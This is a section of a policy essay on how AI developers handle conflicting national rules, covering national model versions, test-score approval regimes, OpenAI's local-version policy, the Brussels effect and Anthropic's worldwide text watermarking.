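The formal test assumes that the developer continues to serve every country. Without that assumption it would find hardly any conflicts, because a company can obey most pairs of laws by leaving one of the markets. The test also checks one answer at a time, while some requirements apply to the model as a whole. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) argues that, under the copyright rules in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, an American company that trained on a pirate website run from Ukraine would be unable to sell its services in the EU. This overstates the rule, because the code is voluntary, but the example shows why demands about training are hard to meet country by country. Users in Berlin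 and Brasília talk to a model trained on the same data, so two states with incompatible demands about that data would force the developer to train two models.

### Three states and four requests

The three governments in this example are a kingdom, a federation with strong protections for speech, and a republic that claims Taiwan. Their rules are invented, though the republic's rule on Taiwan is modelled on China's position.

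| Request | Republic | Kingdom | Federation | What works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who should I vote for?" | No recommendation | A link to the official election site | Equal space for every party | One answer everywhere |
| An essay, which may carry a hidden mark showing that AI wrote it | The mark is compulsory | No rule | No rule | One answer everywhere |
| "Is Taiwan a separate country?" | Must present Taiwan as part of the republic | No rule | Must present the status as disputed | National versions |
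| A satire of the king | No rule | Forbidden, for users in every country | Chatbots may not refuse lawful satire | Neither |

A model can meet all three rules on voting advice, though they appear to conflict, by summarizing each party's programme at equal length, adding the link and recommending nobody. The hidden mark requirement is easier to meet, because only the republic has a rule about it and the developer can mark the model's essays everywhere.

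Marking essays becomes harder if the federation bans hidden marks as a form of covert tracking. The developer could then mark essays for users in the republic but not for users in the federation. These national versions would no longer work if the republic required a mark on all AI text that its residents read, wherever it was generated. Any essay written in the federation might be sent to the republic, so the developer would have to mark them all, which the federation would forbid.

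On Taiwan, the developer needs two answers, one for use in each state. A model could try to give a single answer by attributing the claims, for example by saying that the republic regards the island as its territory and that the island governs itself. The federation would accept that, but it is hard to predict from a written rule whether the republic would. The real Chinese standard, GB/T 45654-2025, issued as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists "undermining national unity" as a risk, but the list does not mention Taiwan. A lenient official might pass the attributed answer, while a strict one might fail any answer that acknowledges a dispute. Real laws seldom define acceptable answers as precisely as the formal test requires, so a developer often learns whether two requirements are incompatible only by asking or by getting it wrong.

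The two approvals truly conflict over the satire. When a user in the federation asks for it, the kingdom forbids the model to write it and the federation forbids the model to refuse. Leaving the kingdom's market would not bring the developer into compliance with the kingdom's law, because the ban covers users everywhere, but the kingdom would have fewer ways to penalize it.

This result depends on both rules. If the kingdom's ban stopped at its border, two versions of the chatbot would be enough. If the federation only allowed satire, the developer could refuse it worldwide and comply with both governments, so there would be no conflict under *Hartford Fire*. The kingdom would then decide what people in the federation can read, and federation law would not prevent it.

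### When a state approves by test score

A state can approve a model even if it rejects some of the model's answers. Under China's standard, a model is accepted if 90 percent of a sample of its answers pass.

Suppose two states use this method, each with a bank of 2,000 questions and a pass mark that allows 200 unacceptable answers. The banks share 100 questions for which no answer is acceptable to both states. On the other questions in each bank, the model gives an unacceptable answer 5 percent of the time. The pass mark and the bank size, which is the Chinese minimum, are real, but the other numbers are invented.

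If the model sides with the first state on all 100 shared questions, it gives that state 95 bad answers (5 percent of the other 1,900) and scores 95.25 percent. It gives the second state 195 bad answers, the 100 shared questions plus 95 ordinary failures, and scores 90.25 percent. The model passes both tests even though it contradicts the second state on every question where the two disagree.

| Disputed questions in both banks | Whose side the model takes | Score in the first state | Score in the second state |
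|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | The first state's, every time | 95.25% | 90.25% |
| 100 | Each state's, half the time | 92.75% | 92.75% |
| 200 | The first state's, every time | 95.5% | 85.5% (fails) |
| 200 | Each state's, half the time | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 300 | Each state's, half the time | 88.25% (fails) | 88.25% (fails) |

The limit on disputed questions comes from adding the two tests together. The states tolerate 400 bad answers in total. Each disputed question produces one bad answer, whichever side the model takes, and the model also fails 5 percent of the undisputed questions on each test. With *k* disputed questions, the model can pass both tests only if *k* + 2 × 0.05 × (2,000 − *k*) is no more than 400, which allows up to 222 disputed questions, or about 11 percent of each bank. If the model never failed an undisputed question, the limit would be 400.

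A developer would want some margin, because assessors test only a sample of the question bank. If they draw 1,000 questions at random, a model that would score 90.25 percent on the whole bank passes about two times in three, and the Chinese method requires a pass on two separate checks. A model at 92.75 percent passes almost every time. So a compromise that falls slightly short of what both governments want is safer for the developer than siding mostly with one of them.

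Under these rules, two states can hold incompatible views on a hundred questions and still approve the same model. But the calculation gives all questions equal weight, although governments consider some more important than others. India issued its 2024 advisory after one answer about Narendra Modi, and a Turkish court partly blocked Grok over particular insults, so a good average would have helped neither company. In China, too, the ban on prohibited content applies to each answer, so a provider with an accepted filing can still be ordered to correct a single reply.

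A state can also close the gap on purpose. It could require 90 percent within each type of risk. If the test had 50 questions on separatism, a model could then get only five of them wrong, and one that sided with the other state on that subject would fail the test. Or the state could add disputed questions to its bank until no model that satisfied the other state could pass. The conflict stays softened only as long as neither government cares much about the disputed questions.

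### Is refusal a neutral answer?

Refusing seems to offer a way out of these conflicts, since a model that declines to discuss Taiwan contradicts nobody. In the formal test, if every state's set of acceptable answers includes a refusal, a developer can satisfy them all by refusing everywhere. States that only forbid things can therefore never put a developer in a true conflict, no matter how much they forbid or how far abroad their bans apply.

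A single duty to answer removes that guarantee. The federation's rule on satire is such a duty, and without it the kingdom's ban would not have conflicted with anything. China has a broader one, which lets a model refuse at most 5 percent of test questions on subjects such as the country's political system and history. It makes sense that the duty covers these subjects, because a government with an official account of its history wants people to hear it, and a chatbot that refuses to answer is nearly as unhelpful to that government as one that disagrees.

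Even with a 5 percent allowance, a model can refuse every question on one small subject and usually pass. The State Administration for Market Regulation standard requires only 20 questions on history in the smallest permitted bank of 500. If assessors draw 300 of the 500, they will pick about 12 history questions on average, and the model may refuse up to 15 questions in total. A model that refused every history question and answered everything else would pass about 95 percent of the time, though it would still break the rule requiring it to answer. If it also refused a second subject of the same size, it would almost certainly fail.

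Refusal is also less neutral than it looks. When one state wants an answer suppressed and the other would allow it, as with the 1989 protests, silence gives the first state most of what it wants. Silence is closest to neutral when both states want an answer but want opposite ones, as the republic and the federation do on Taiwan. In such cases, though, at least one state is likely to require an answer, and on Taiwan both do.

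How a model refuses can matter as much as whether it does. Under the Federal Trade Commission's proposal, an unexplained gap in the model's answers might count as hidden steering, but the government whose law caused the gap may well prefer that users not hear about it. One state could then require the model to explain a refusal that another state requires it to leave unexplained.

The Chinese rules do let some products refuse to discuss certain subjects. A model built for a specific field may leave subjects outside that field out of its bank of questions to answer, but must then add them to its bank of questions to refuse. If a medical assistant leaves out Taiwan, for example, it must refuse to discuss it in China. Makers of general chatbots cannot use this exception, because their products are meant to talk about everything.

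## One model in several national versions

When no single answer satisfies every government, a developer can often obey them all by having the model answer differently in each country. The developer has to identify each user's country and change the answer at some stage, from training the model to displaying its output.

### How a developer makes a national version

A website usually guesses a visitor's country from the internet address. A company that knows its customers can also check their phone number, payment card or account country. Apple relies on purchases and settings for the AI features it is bringing to iPhones in mainland China. According to *Alibaba, Apple partner to bring Qwen to Apple Intelligence for users* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the features go to users in China who bought a suitable iPhone, and to those who have set both their device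 region and Apple account country to China.

Once the developer knows the country, the easiest change is to add a paragraph to the system prompt. It might tell the model to use official place names, or to send every question about voting to the electoral commission. Someone can write or delete it in an afternoon. However, the model does not always follow it, especially in long conversations or when a user argues. Users also normally cannot read it.

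A filter works on the finished reply, so it still functions when the model ignores its instructions. TechNode reported that code in a test version of iOS 27 pointed to a mainland Chinese edition of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. An unnamed local company would supply a "security mechanism", which the phone would download and update automatically. BGR's earlier article, *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*, described a similar design, in which Apple's own models run on the phone and a layer from Alibaba censors what the government objects to. Automatic updates would suit China's rule that providers update their keyword lists every week. But a filter can only remove or replace text, and it blocks harmless sentences that contain a listed word while missing forbidden claims that are worded differently. A filter would also not be enough for a Chinese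 filing, because the national standard scores the model's answers before any filtering.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The main expense is probably paying people to write and grade examples in the local language, and it recurs with every new model. When a user pushes back, a fine-tuned model keeps to its intended position more reliably than a prompted one, but the developer cannot easily limit the change to one subject. Users have almost no way to notice the change, because an answer that omits something reads as fluently as any other.

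The most thorough method is to use a different model. In the United States, Apple pairs its own technology with ChatGPT, which is not available in China, so Siri on Chinese iPhones will pass some questions to Alibaba's Qwen instead. Apple and Alibaba confirmed this on October 31, 2026, and the public launch is due in December. Users have to switch Qwen on, and Apple asks for consent before sending it a question, document or image. Apple's own models run the other features. The Indian Express' *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*, which cites three unnamed people, reports that Apple trained a separate language model for China. It is unclear which tasks that model handles and which go to Qwen.

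Apple's launch in China was slow and had problems even with a local partner. China's internet regulator registered Apple's service in July 2026, and Engadget's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* reported in October that the industry ministry had also cleared Alibaba's models. When the first test version came out in November, some users could not log in to Qwen, and Siri answered some questions with search results from Baidu, according to Global Times' *Apple rolls out beta update with Apple Intelligence for Chinese mainland market*.

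Roughly, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Cost | Reliability | What a user can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Very low | Weak, because a persistent user can often get round it | Usually nothing, unless the prompt leaks |
| Filter | Low at first, with constant upkeep | Good on listed words, poor on paraphrases | Replies that stop, vanish or turn into a notice |
| Fine-tuning | Moderate, and repeated for each new model | More consistent, but with side effects on other subjects | Almost nothing without another version to compare |
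| Different model | Very high to train, much lower to license | Depends on the other model | The partner's name, if the company shows it |

Errors in locating users add to errors in the method used to adapt the model. Suppose a developer correctly locates 98 percent of a country's users, and its filter catches 97 percent of forbidden answers. The 2 percent of users it misplaces see all the forbidden answers and the rest see 3 percent of them, so about 5 percent get through overall. Each additional version also needs its own tests and repairs, which is one reason firms often prefer a single policy.

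### OpenAI's rules for local versions

OpenAI published its policy on local versions on February 6, 2026. Some of the policy's limits apply to every use of OpenAI's models, including uses under OpenAI for Countries, its programme for governments. OpenAI says it will not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, among other severe harms. It also rules out using them for manipulation or large-scale exclusion, or to erode participation in civic life.

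OpenAI makes stricter promises about the products it offers directly to consumers, such as the ordinary ChatGPT. A local ChatGPT may sound different, but OpenAI rules out any change to "the substance or balance of facts presented". It promises to give notice when it leaves out content for legal reasons, without revealing that content, and to point out anything it has added.

These consumer promises are hard to keep together. If a country bans any mention of a massacre, ChatGPT might describe the monuments on the square where it happened and add that it has left out some historical information for legal reasons. The omission changes the balance of facts because the missing part is the most important. The notice still helps, since readers who know something is missing can look for it elsewhere. But the promise about facts holds only if it excludes omissions required by law, a reading that the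 Model Spec's exception for legal compliance supports.

On the same day, Semafor published *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). It reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Emirati AI company, on a version for the United Arab Emirates that would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. These details came from unnamed people, and some were still undecided. OpenAI officials said on the record that the version was for the country's government. The public would keep the global ChatGPT, adapted to Emirati law, with a message whenever a request was restricted. For example, Albergotti wrote, in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, ChatGPT might tell someone who asks about gay rights that the request is illegal there.

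The policy and the report are compatible, because a government version probably falls outside the consumer promises. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) encourages companies that build on OpenAI's models, and administrators of organizations' ChatGPT accounts, to follow those principles but does not require it. OpenAI also explained in March 2026 that objectivity is a default that developers can override with an explicit instruction. A ministry's assistant could therefore, it seems, follow the monarchy's political line without breaching the policy. The ban on manipulation would still apply. Civil servants who know whose assistant they are using are hardly being manipulated, but that would change if the ministry put the same assistant on a public website without saying how it had been tuned.

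OpenAI has commercial reasons to be accommodating. MGX, an investment vehicle that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. Albergotti reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was seeking another $50 billion, and that Emirati capital could prove crucial to raising it.

Estonia's pilot for students also uses an organizational product, ChatGPT Edu. Nothing suggests anyone wants it to distort facts, but a curriculum contains judgments as well as facts. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, which Russian officials deny. A chatbot that follows the Estonian curriculum takes Estonia's side in that dispute, as most Western historians would.

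OpenAI's announcements for the Emirates since February have mostly concerned computing and staff training. In August, OpenAI began letting eligible business and education customers have their answers computed entirely on processors inside the country, an option previously available only in the United States and Europe, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» توفر حلول «استضافة الاستدلال» في الإمارات*. This gives the Emirates more control over the machines but does not change what the model says. In November, Gulf News' *80% of young adults use ChatGPT weekly, OpenAI executive says* (2026) reported that a government department was piloting AI training for 20,000 employees and that 40,000 people at the state oil company ADNOC had access to ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. As of December 2026, no launch of the special government version is publicly known.

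### Borders that depend on the viewer

Google Maps draws some borders differently depending on where the viewer is. Janowicz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Truth?*, use this example to introduce "geo-alignment", the idea that an answer can be appropriate in one place and not in another. They argue that a system cannot make statements about Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, without knowing the user's origin and current location.

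Their definition compares two sets of probabilities. For a question *q* asked in a place *g*, let L be the mix of answers that would be appropriate there, and let S be the mix the system gives. The system is geo-aligned if the difference between L and S stays below a chosen tolerance for every question and every place. One way to measure the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum, over all possible answers *o*, of L(*o*) times the logarithm of L(*o*)/S(*o*).

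Janowicz and colleagues use the example of pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that some countries sell over the counter and others only on prescription, and that can get athletes into trouble for doping. They suppose that the right mix of answers to "Can I buy it over the counter?" in the United States is 80 percent "With an ID", 15 percent "Requires prescription" and 5 percent "Careful with doping". They then score systems by how far their answers are from this mix, so lower scores are better. A system that almost always gives the ID answer scores about 0.77. One that splits its answers 70, 20 and 10 percent is much closer, at about 0.03, although it mentions doping too often. When the researchers tested real AI systems in June 2025, several gave only an American answer and none mentioned doping.

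This measure is less suited to political requirements because it penalizes leaving out an answer far more than adding one. If a state accepts only one answer, L is 100 percent for that answer, and a model that gives a forbidden answer one time in ten scores only about 0.11. That is far better than the 0.77 of the system that neglected the rarer answers about medicine, but a government that acts over a single insult would not consider it better. Janowicz and colleagues allow the tolerance to vary by question and place, and it would have to be close to zero in such cases.

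Someone also has to decide what L is. For medicine, the law mostly settles it. For Kashmir, the Indian government's view and a survey of residents could produce different mixes, and the formula works with either. Janowicz and colleagues hope that models can learn local norms from geography, since nearby places tend to have similar laws and customs, though they accept that similarity does not always follow distance. Territorial disputes are a problem for this approach because they are usually between neighbours.

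Adapting a chatbot to one country also takes more changes than adapting a map, where the company can redraw one line. For instance, India's highest mountain is K2 if we accept India's claim to all of Kashmir, and Kangchenjunga if we count only the territory that India controls. A keyword filter would probably miss this exchange, since neither the question nor the answer needs to mention Kashmir. A consistent Indian version would need the same adjustment in answers about area, population, rivers and neighbouring countries.

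### Where splitting fails

Developers have to choose whether a traveller gets the version for their home country or for the country they are visiting. Under Apple's rule, a phone with its region and account set to China would presumably keep its Chinese features on a trip to Berlin. A chatbot that chose its version by internet address would switch to the German one on arrival. If China claimed authority over its citizens abroad and Germany claimed it over everyone within its borders, both countries' demands would apply to the traveller, and separate national versions would no longer keep those demands separate.

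Users can also hide their location, most easily with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country. A developer could respond by asking for identity documents, but this would reduce everyone's privacy. Even without such checks, Janowicz and colleagues note, giving a system more information about a user's context can make its answers fit better but harms privacy in ways that researchers do not yet understand well.

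Developers of downloadable models could publish one set of weights for each country, but they could not control where each set was used, because anyone could download any of them. Albergotti expects some users in countries with strict censorship to choose open models that run on their own devices, and he thinks dissidents may circulate versions tuned to criticize their rulers. Downloads also spread restrictions, such as those in DeepSeek's weights.

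Text from a national version can reach readers in countries where that version isn't available. If an official in Abu Dhabi uses the government version to draft an English briefing and a newspaper in Berlin prints parts of it, German readers get text from a model that the developer tuned for Emirati officials. Even if the model had shown the official a notice about omitted content, that notice would have stayed in the chat window.

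AI agents, which carry out tasks by using websites and other software, make the user's location even less important. Suppose a user in Texas asks an agent to order pseudoephedrine for a holiday in a country that requires a prescription. The user, the pharmacy and the delivery address may all be in different places, and a version chosen for Texas would account for only the user's location. The same problem arises with speech if an agent writes a satire of a king in one country and posts it on a website in another. In the formal test for conflicts, more states then have a claim on a single answer, and separate versions work less often. Agents can also act abroad when nobody intended it. Cabral (2026), in *OpenAI admits governments among 'dozens' of entities that could be infiltrated*, reported that OpenAI's models had accessed US government websites days after a similar incident in Australia.

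### Blocking, withholding and building at home

If a developer and a government cannot agree on a version, the government can block the model. In 2025, a Turkish court was able to block only some of Grok's content because Grok posts publicly on the social network X, where each post has its own address. A private conversation with a chatbot has no such address, so a court that objects to one usually has to either block the whole service or order the company to change it.

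Governments can also ban a model only in their own offices, which works like a purchasing condition and leaves citizens free to use it at home. Australia, Taiwan and Italy have barred DeepSeek from government systems, according to an agency summary in The Free Press Journal (2026) of an East Asia Forum article. The summary also gives estimates that downloads of the DeepSeek app fell from 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026. The drop is steep even allowing for the shorter period, but the figures do not show that the bans caused it.

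Sometimes a developer withholds a model from a region instead. In 2024 Meta withheld an advanced version of Llama, its family of downloadable models, from the EU and blamed "unpredictable" regulators, according to *The Geopolitics of AI Regulation*. The version was multimodal, meaning it could handle images as well as text. Meta could not stop Europeans from copying files that were already online, so it relied on the licence for Llama 3.2, which denied EU residents and EU-based companies the rights to the multimodal models. The licence still let them use products that others had built with those models.

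Apple did something similar in 2026, when it announced on June 8 that the EU's Digital Markets Act had delayed Siri AI, the new version of its assistant, on iPhones and iPads. Apple repeated in a notice in its *macOS 27* announcement that the assistant cannot ship in the EU with iOS 27. The Act is a competition law, so this was not a dispute about the assistant's values. Hüber reported in *Qwen-Chatbot* that iPhones in China will not have Siri AI at first either. Companies that run app stores can also withhold other developers' products. In 2023, before China's rules on generative AI took effect, Apple removed nearly a hundred apps with chatbot services from its Chinese store.

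A state can also pay for its own model. Switzerland has Apertus, and the Emirates have Jais, an Arabic model whose third generation came out in October 2026. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's new Arabic AI can understand dialects, retain English terms* (2026) describes training focused on Arabic dialects and cultural knowledge, and a companion model that transcribes speech from 19 Arab countries. One of Jais's two makers is a unit of G42, which is also working with OpenAI on the special ChatGPT.

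The Emirates' use of both approaches suggests that neither is enough alone. In Albergotti's view, only the United States and China can build the most capable models, so a national model elsewhere is likely to be weaker than the foreign ones its citizens can use. OpenAI's regional policy lead told Gulf News that nearly 80 percent of Emirati residents aged 18 to 34 use ChatGPT every week. If the company's figure for its own product is even roughly right, a government that controls its national model's values still has little influence over what most young people read.

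### One system or two

Suppose two governments have each approved the version of a model that their own citizens use. This could count as one system with two approvals or as two systems with one approval each. The difference matters to a third government that wants to rely on those approvals, and to any effort to ratify a model's values, because if the systems are separate, each has the agreement of only one government.

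Treating each set of weights as a separate model would be simple but too strict. Every routine update changes the weights, so OpenAI would have created a new model each time it adjusted GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. Grouping all versions that share a common ancestor is too loose, because copies of DeepSeek-R1 that outsiders have altered to remove the censorship would still count as the model that Chinese rules allowed.

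Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification took more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A developer can change a model's political answers with far less than that. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that regulators like such technical measures because they are easy to define, although they are often poor proxies for harm.

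A better criterion is whether the evidence that persuaded the state holds for both versions. If it does, they count as one system for that approval, so the answer depends on what the state examined. Car makers face a similar rule in practice. A new bumper, for example, can require another crash test without affecting the approval of the engine's emissions.

| Change to the model | State tested the unfiltered answers | State judged what users see | State ratified the written text |
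|---|---|---|---|
| Filter added | One system | Two | One, unless the filter removes what the text promises |
| Fine-tuned | Two, until a new test shows otherwise | Two | One, if the tuning follows the text |
| Model replaced | Two | Two | One, if both models follow the text |

A filter doesn't change a model's weights, so a test of the model's unfiltered answers is equally informative no matter where the developer turns the filter on. China's standard scores models with this kind of test. A European regulator assessing the whole service would learn little from the Chinese score, because the product Europeans use has different filters or none.

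Fine-tuning is the difficult case, and a second test can show how much the two versions differ. In the earlier example with two banks of 2,000 questions, 100 of them disputed, a model that sided with the first state scored 95.25 percent on that state's test. If the developer tuned a copy to side with the second state on those 100 questions and changed nothing else, the copy would score 90.25 percent on the first state's test. A score of 85 percent would mean that the tuning had affected other subjects. Even at 90.25 percent, new errors could be offset by corrections of old ones, so the testers should compare the answers question by question. If only the disputed answers differ, the first state can treat the copy as its approved model with a known list of exceptions.

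It also matters who does the tuning. Wang and colleagues point out that people can fine-tune a model without knowing how its makers built it, and that the makers may not know what others will do with it. If a state approved a model because it trusted OpenAI's procedures, that approval would be no reason to trust a copy that a ministry had tuned further on its own.

When a company replaces the model, almost no approval of the old one applies to the new one. Approval of ChatGPT's answers in Siri is no evidence about Qwen's, even though the button and the voice are the same. Approval of a text can still apply, because two unrelated models could both be trained towards one ratified document, and a legislature might reasonably regard both as carrying out its decision. The legislature would need to test each model separately to find out whether it does. Because the approval covers the text rather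 than the model, a developer can also violate it without changing the weights. If a parliament approved a text under which no topic is off limits, a filter that removed every mention of 1989 would violate that text.

Wang and colleagues would regulate particular uses and their effects instead of the model itself. For software that screens job applicants, this avoids most of the problem, since the regulator can examine each product where employers use it. The approach is less helpful to a government that cares how a chatbot describes the nation's history, because the same account can appear in a school essay, a travel guide or a business report. The government would also still have to say which versions of the model its approval covers.

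## The Brussels effect and its limits

A developer that prefers one policy to several national versions has to decide whose rules to follow, and a large market with strict rules is usually the hardest to ignore. Those rules often come from the EU, so the law professor Anu Bradford named this pattern the Brussels effect in her 2012 article of the same name, which she expanded into a book in 2020.

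The effect takes two forms. In the de facto form, companies apply EU rules to customers elsewhere, although no law there requires it. In the de jure form, other lawmakers copy the rules. The de facto form can lead to the de jure one, because a company that has already paid to comply everywhere would like its competitors at home to pay too. A review of Bradford's book from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, gives the example of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. American technology firms first worried about its cost and later lobbied Congress to use it as a template.

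### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, a shorter version of the original article, argued that a rule spreads through the market only under five conditions.

1. The market must be too valuable to give up. American car makers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, largely ignored the EU's rules on toxic metals and recycling in cars, while Japanese and Korean makers followed them.
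2. The regulator needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that ignore them.
3. Its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, because a product that meets the strictest standard will normally satisfy the others.
4. The thing it regulates must not be able to move away. Investors can take their money to another country if a tax is too high, but consumers mostly stay where they are.
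5. The product or conduct must be hard to divide, so that keeping several standards costs more than following the strictest one everywhere.

Bradford's examples show that the fifth condition can be met for many reasons. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. American authorities had cleared the deal, but it could not go ahead because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Dow Chemical could have made different products for different markets, but chose to bring all its production into line with EU chemicals law. Wages, by contrast, are easy to divide because a company can pay the legal minimum in each country, so European labour law has little effect on pay in Asia.

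Chatbots meet most of these conditions in the EU, but not always the fifth, because a company can change a chatbot's answers for one country much more easily than it can change the training data. Bradford noted that companies may find new ways to divide a product when a rule gives them a reason to.

The third condition also holds less reliably for values than for chemicals. Limits on a toxic substance can be higher or lower, so a product that meets the lowest one satisfies every government. But two rules about how a chatbot should describe Taiwan may be incompatible. Bradford expected that when one country is stricter on one point and another country is stricter on a second, companies would meet both demands, which is possible only if the demands are compatible.

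### A forecast for the AI Act

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the theory to the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act. They published their forecast three months before ChatGPT came out, and the Commission's draft had no separate rules for the models behind chatbots.

Much of the analysis in "The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" depends on how early in development a company has to create a separate version, which the paper calls "forking". If a rule affects the training data, the company may need two models and two development processes. If it requires only a notice on the screen, the company can add the notice for European users and leave everyone else's product alone. Tesla, for example, once reduced the functions of its driver-assistance system in Europe through a software update.

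| Part of the draft Act | Expected de facto effect | Main reason | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices with AI | Likely | Makers tend to sell one product worldwide, and repeating safety studies is expensive | Duties postponed to August 2028 |
| Software for hiring and managing workers | Plausible | Depends on whether customers elsewhere see EU compliance as a sign of quality | Duties postponed to December 2027 |
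| Credit scoring, policing and other local uses | Unlikely | Companies and agencies already work country by country | Duties postponed to December 2027 |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Compliance might require changes in training | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Weak | A notice for Europeans alone is cheap | In force since August 2026 |
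| Banned uses | Unlikely | A ban removes a product and leaves nothing to export | In force since February 2025 |

Siegmann and Anderljung called their conclusions tentative and gave no probabilities. They were most confident about the high-risk systems that multinational companies sell. They thought the Act's most important influence abroad might be on other lawmakers, who could copy its checks for such systems. They had some precedent in a 2019 study they cite, which found that 58 percent of popular websites gave American users two GDPR rights, to have their data erased and to move it elsewhere.

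Siegmann and Anderljung's firmest predictions are still untested because the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. A company has little reason to apply a rule worldwide before it applies in Europe. The delay probably also makes the duties less attractive for other countries to copy, since the EU itself decided that companies needed more time. Vietnam's AI law resembles the EU's, which may be a de jure Brussels effect, but Siegmann and Anderljung warn that it is hard to tell whether a country has copied the EU or responded to the same problem in a similar way.

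They also made the simplifying assumption, which has since become important, that any product that complies with EU law is legal everywhere else. They noted that incompatible rules in another country would undermine the Brussels effect.

### Comparing three responses to an EU rule

Suppose a developer earns €400 million a year in the EU, after paying for compliance there, and €1.6 billion a year elsewhere. The EU then adopts a new rule. All numbers in this example are invented, and revenue is counted as profit for simplicity. The developer has three options, each with its own annual cost.

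- It can adopt a uniform policy, which means following the EU rule everywhere. This costs *L*, the revenue it loses elsewhere because some customers like the changed product less.
- It can make a separate EU version. This costs *F*, the fixed cost of building, testing and maintaining that version.
- It can leave the EU. This costs *E*, the €400 million it earns there.

A developer that cares only about money chooses the smallest cost:

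- uniform policy if *L* < *F* and *L* < *E*
- separate EU version if *F* < *L* and *F* < *E*
- leaving if *E* < *L* and *E* < *F*

Siegmann and Anderljung compare the first two options in more detail. They also count extra running costs, such as staff to oversee the system for customers abroad, as a cost of a uniform policy, and any tests and documents that other countries demand for the non-EU version as a cost of splitting.

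| Invented EU rule | Share of revenue lost elsewhere | *L* (€ million) | *F* (€ million) | *E* (€ million) | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an invisible mark in text | 0.5% | 8 | 30 | 400 | Uniform policy |
| Refuse certain insults | 1.25% | 20 | 30 | 400 | Uniform policy |
| Give no opinions on political questions | 5% | 80 | 30 | 400 | EU version |
| Remove one source from the training data | 2% | 32 | 500 | 400 | Uniform policy |
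| Remove most news and books from the training data | 30% | 480 | 500 | 400 | Leave the EU |

The rule on insults and the rule removing one training source both spread worldwide, but for different reasons. Few customers care about the insults, so the developer has little reason to keep them elsewhere. Removing the training source everywhere costs the developer more than a separate EU version of the chatbot normally would, but in this case a separate version would mean training a second model, which would cost even more.

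A developer one hundredth as large, with revenue of €20 million, would lose only €0.8 million by withholding political opinions everywhere, but an EU version would still cost it €30 million. So a small company may apply a European rule worldwide that a large one would apply only in Europe, unless it can make its EU version very cheaply, for instance by adding a line to the system prompt.

### Claude's worldwide watermark

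The clearest case so far involves a duty that Siegmann and Anderljung did not expect to spread far beyond the EU. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output so that machines can recognize it, as far as technically feasible. The Commission had published a voluntary code of practice two days earlier, and a company that signs and follows it is presumed to meet the duty. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reported that about 190 organizations had signed the code, including 82 that signed the part for providers. Breaching the marking duty carries the same maximum fine as breaching the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

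Anthropic signed as a provider. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company marks output from supported models wherever it offers Claude, including through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It attaches signed information about origin to image files and watermarks text. It applies the text watermark "at the model level", so it is present whichever Claude product a person uses.

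The watermark uses the many points where a language model has several suitable next words. If "overcast" and "grey" would both fit a sentence about the weather, a random number normally decides between them. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words decide instead. Each word still appears about as often as before, but someone with the key can check whether a text matches the choices the key would have produced, as Anthropic explains in a separate post. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) identifies the method as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and open-sourced.

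In a simplified case, a text has 100 places where two words fit equally well. A person who doesn't know the key will match the key at about 50 of them, and the chance of 75 or more matches by luck is less than one in a million. Short passages are harder to check because a person will match all of ten such places about once in a thousand texts, which is too often for a reliable accusation. Heavy editing, paraphrasing and translation also weaken the signal.

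Anthropic goes beyond the law by marking text for users outside Europe. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that it also marks text Claude has only proofread, although the Act exempts such light assistance. Anthropic gives access to its text detector only to some business customers and, in line with its commitments under the EU code, to certain organizations such as regulators, news media and researchers. An ordinary reader in Brazil may therefore receive marked text but have no way to test it.

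Anthropic's help page says the marks apply worldwide but gives no reason. DesignRush, a trade site for marketing agencies, reports that Anthropic has "no durable way" to limit the watermark by region, but this account is second-hand and does not explain what "durable" means.

The statement is puzzling at first, because the company can estimate where its users are. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka asked why Anthropic couldn't switch the watermark on only for Europeans, since the method works while the model is writing and needs no retraining. According to a United Nations University blog post, the worldwide scope is a choice, because nothing in the Act requires Anthropic to mark a reply to someone in Singapore or São Paulo. The post suggests that the reason for this choice is operational.

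A reader's answer to Raschka is more convincing. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU if people use the output inside it. A consultant in Singapore might ask Claude for a report and send it to a client in Berlin. United Nations University is right about a reply that never leaves Singapore, but Anthropic can only locate the user. It cannot control where the text goes, or tell when Claude writes it whether it will leave. On this reading, marking text only for European users would leave some risk of a fine, which belongs in *F* along with the engineering costs.

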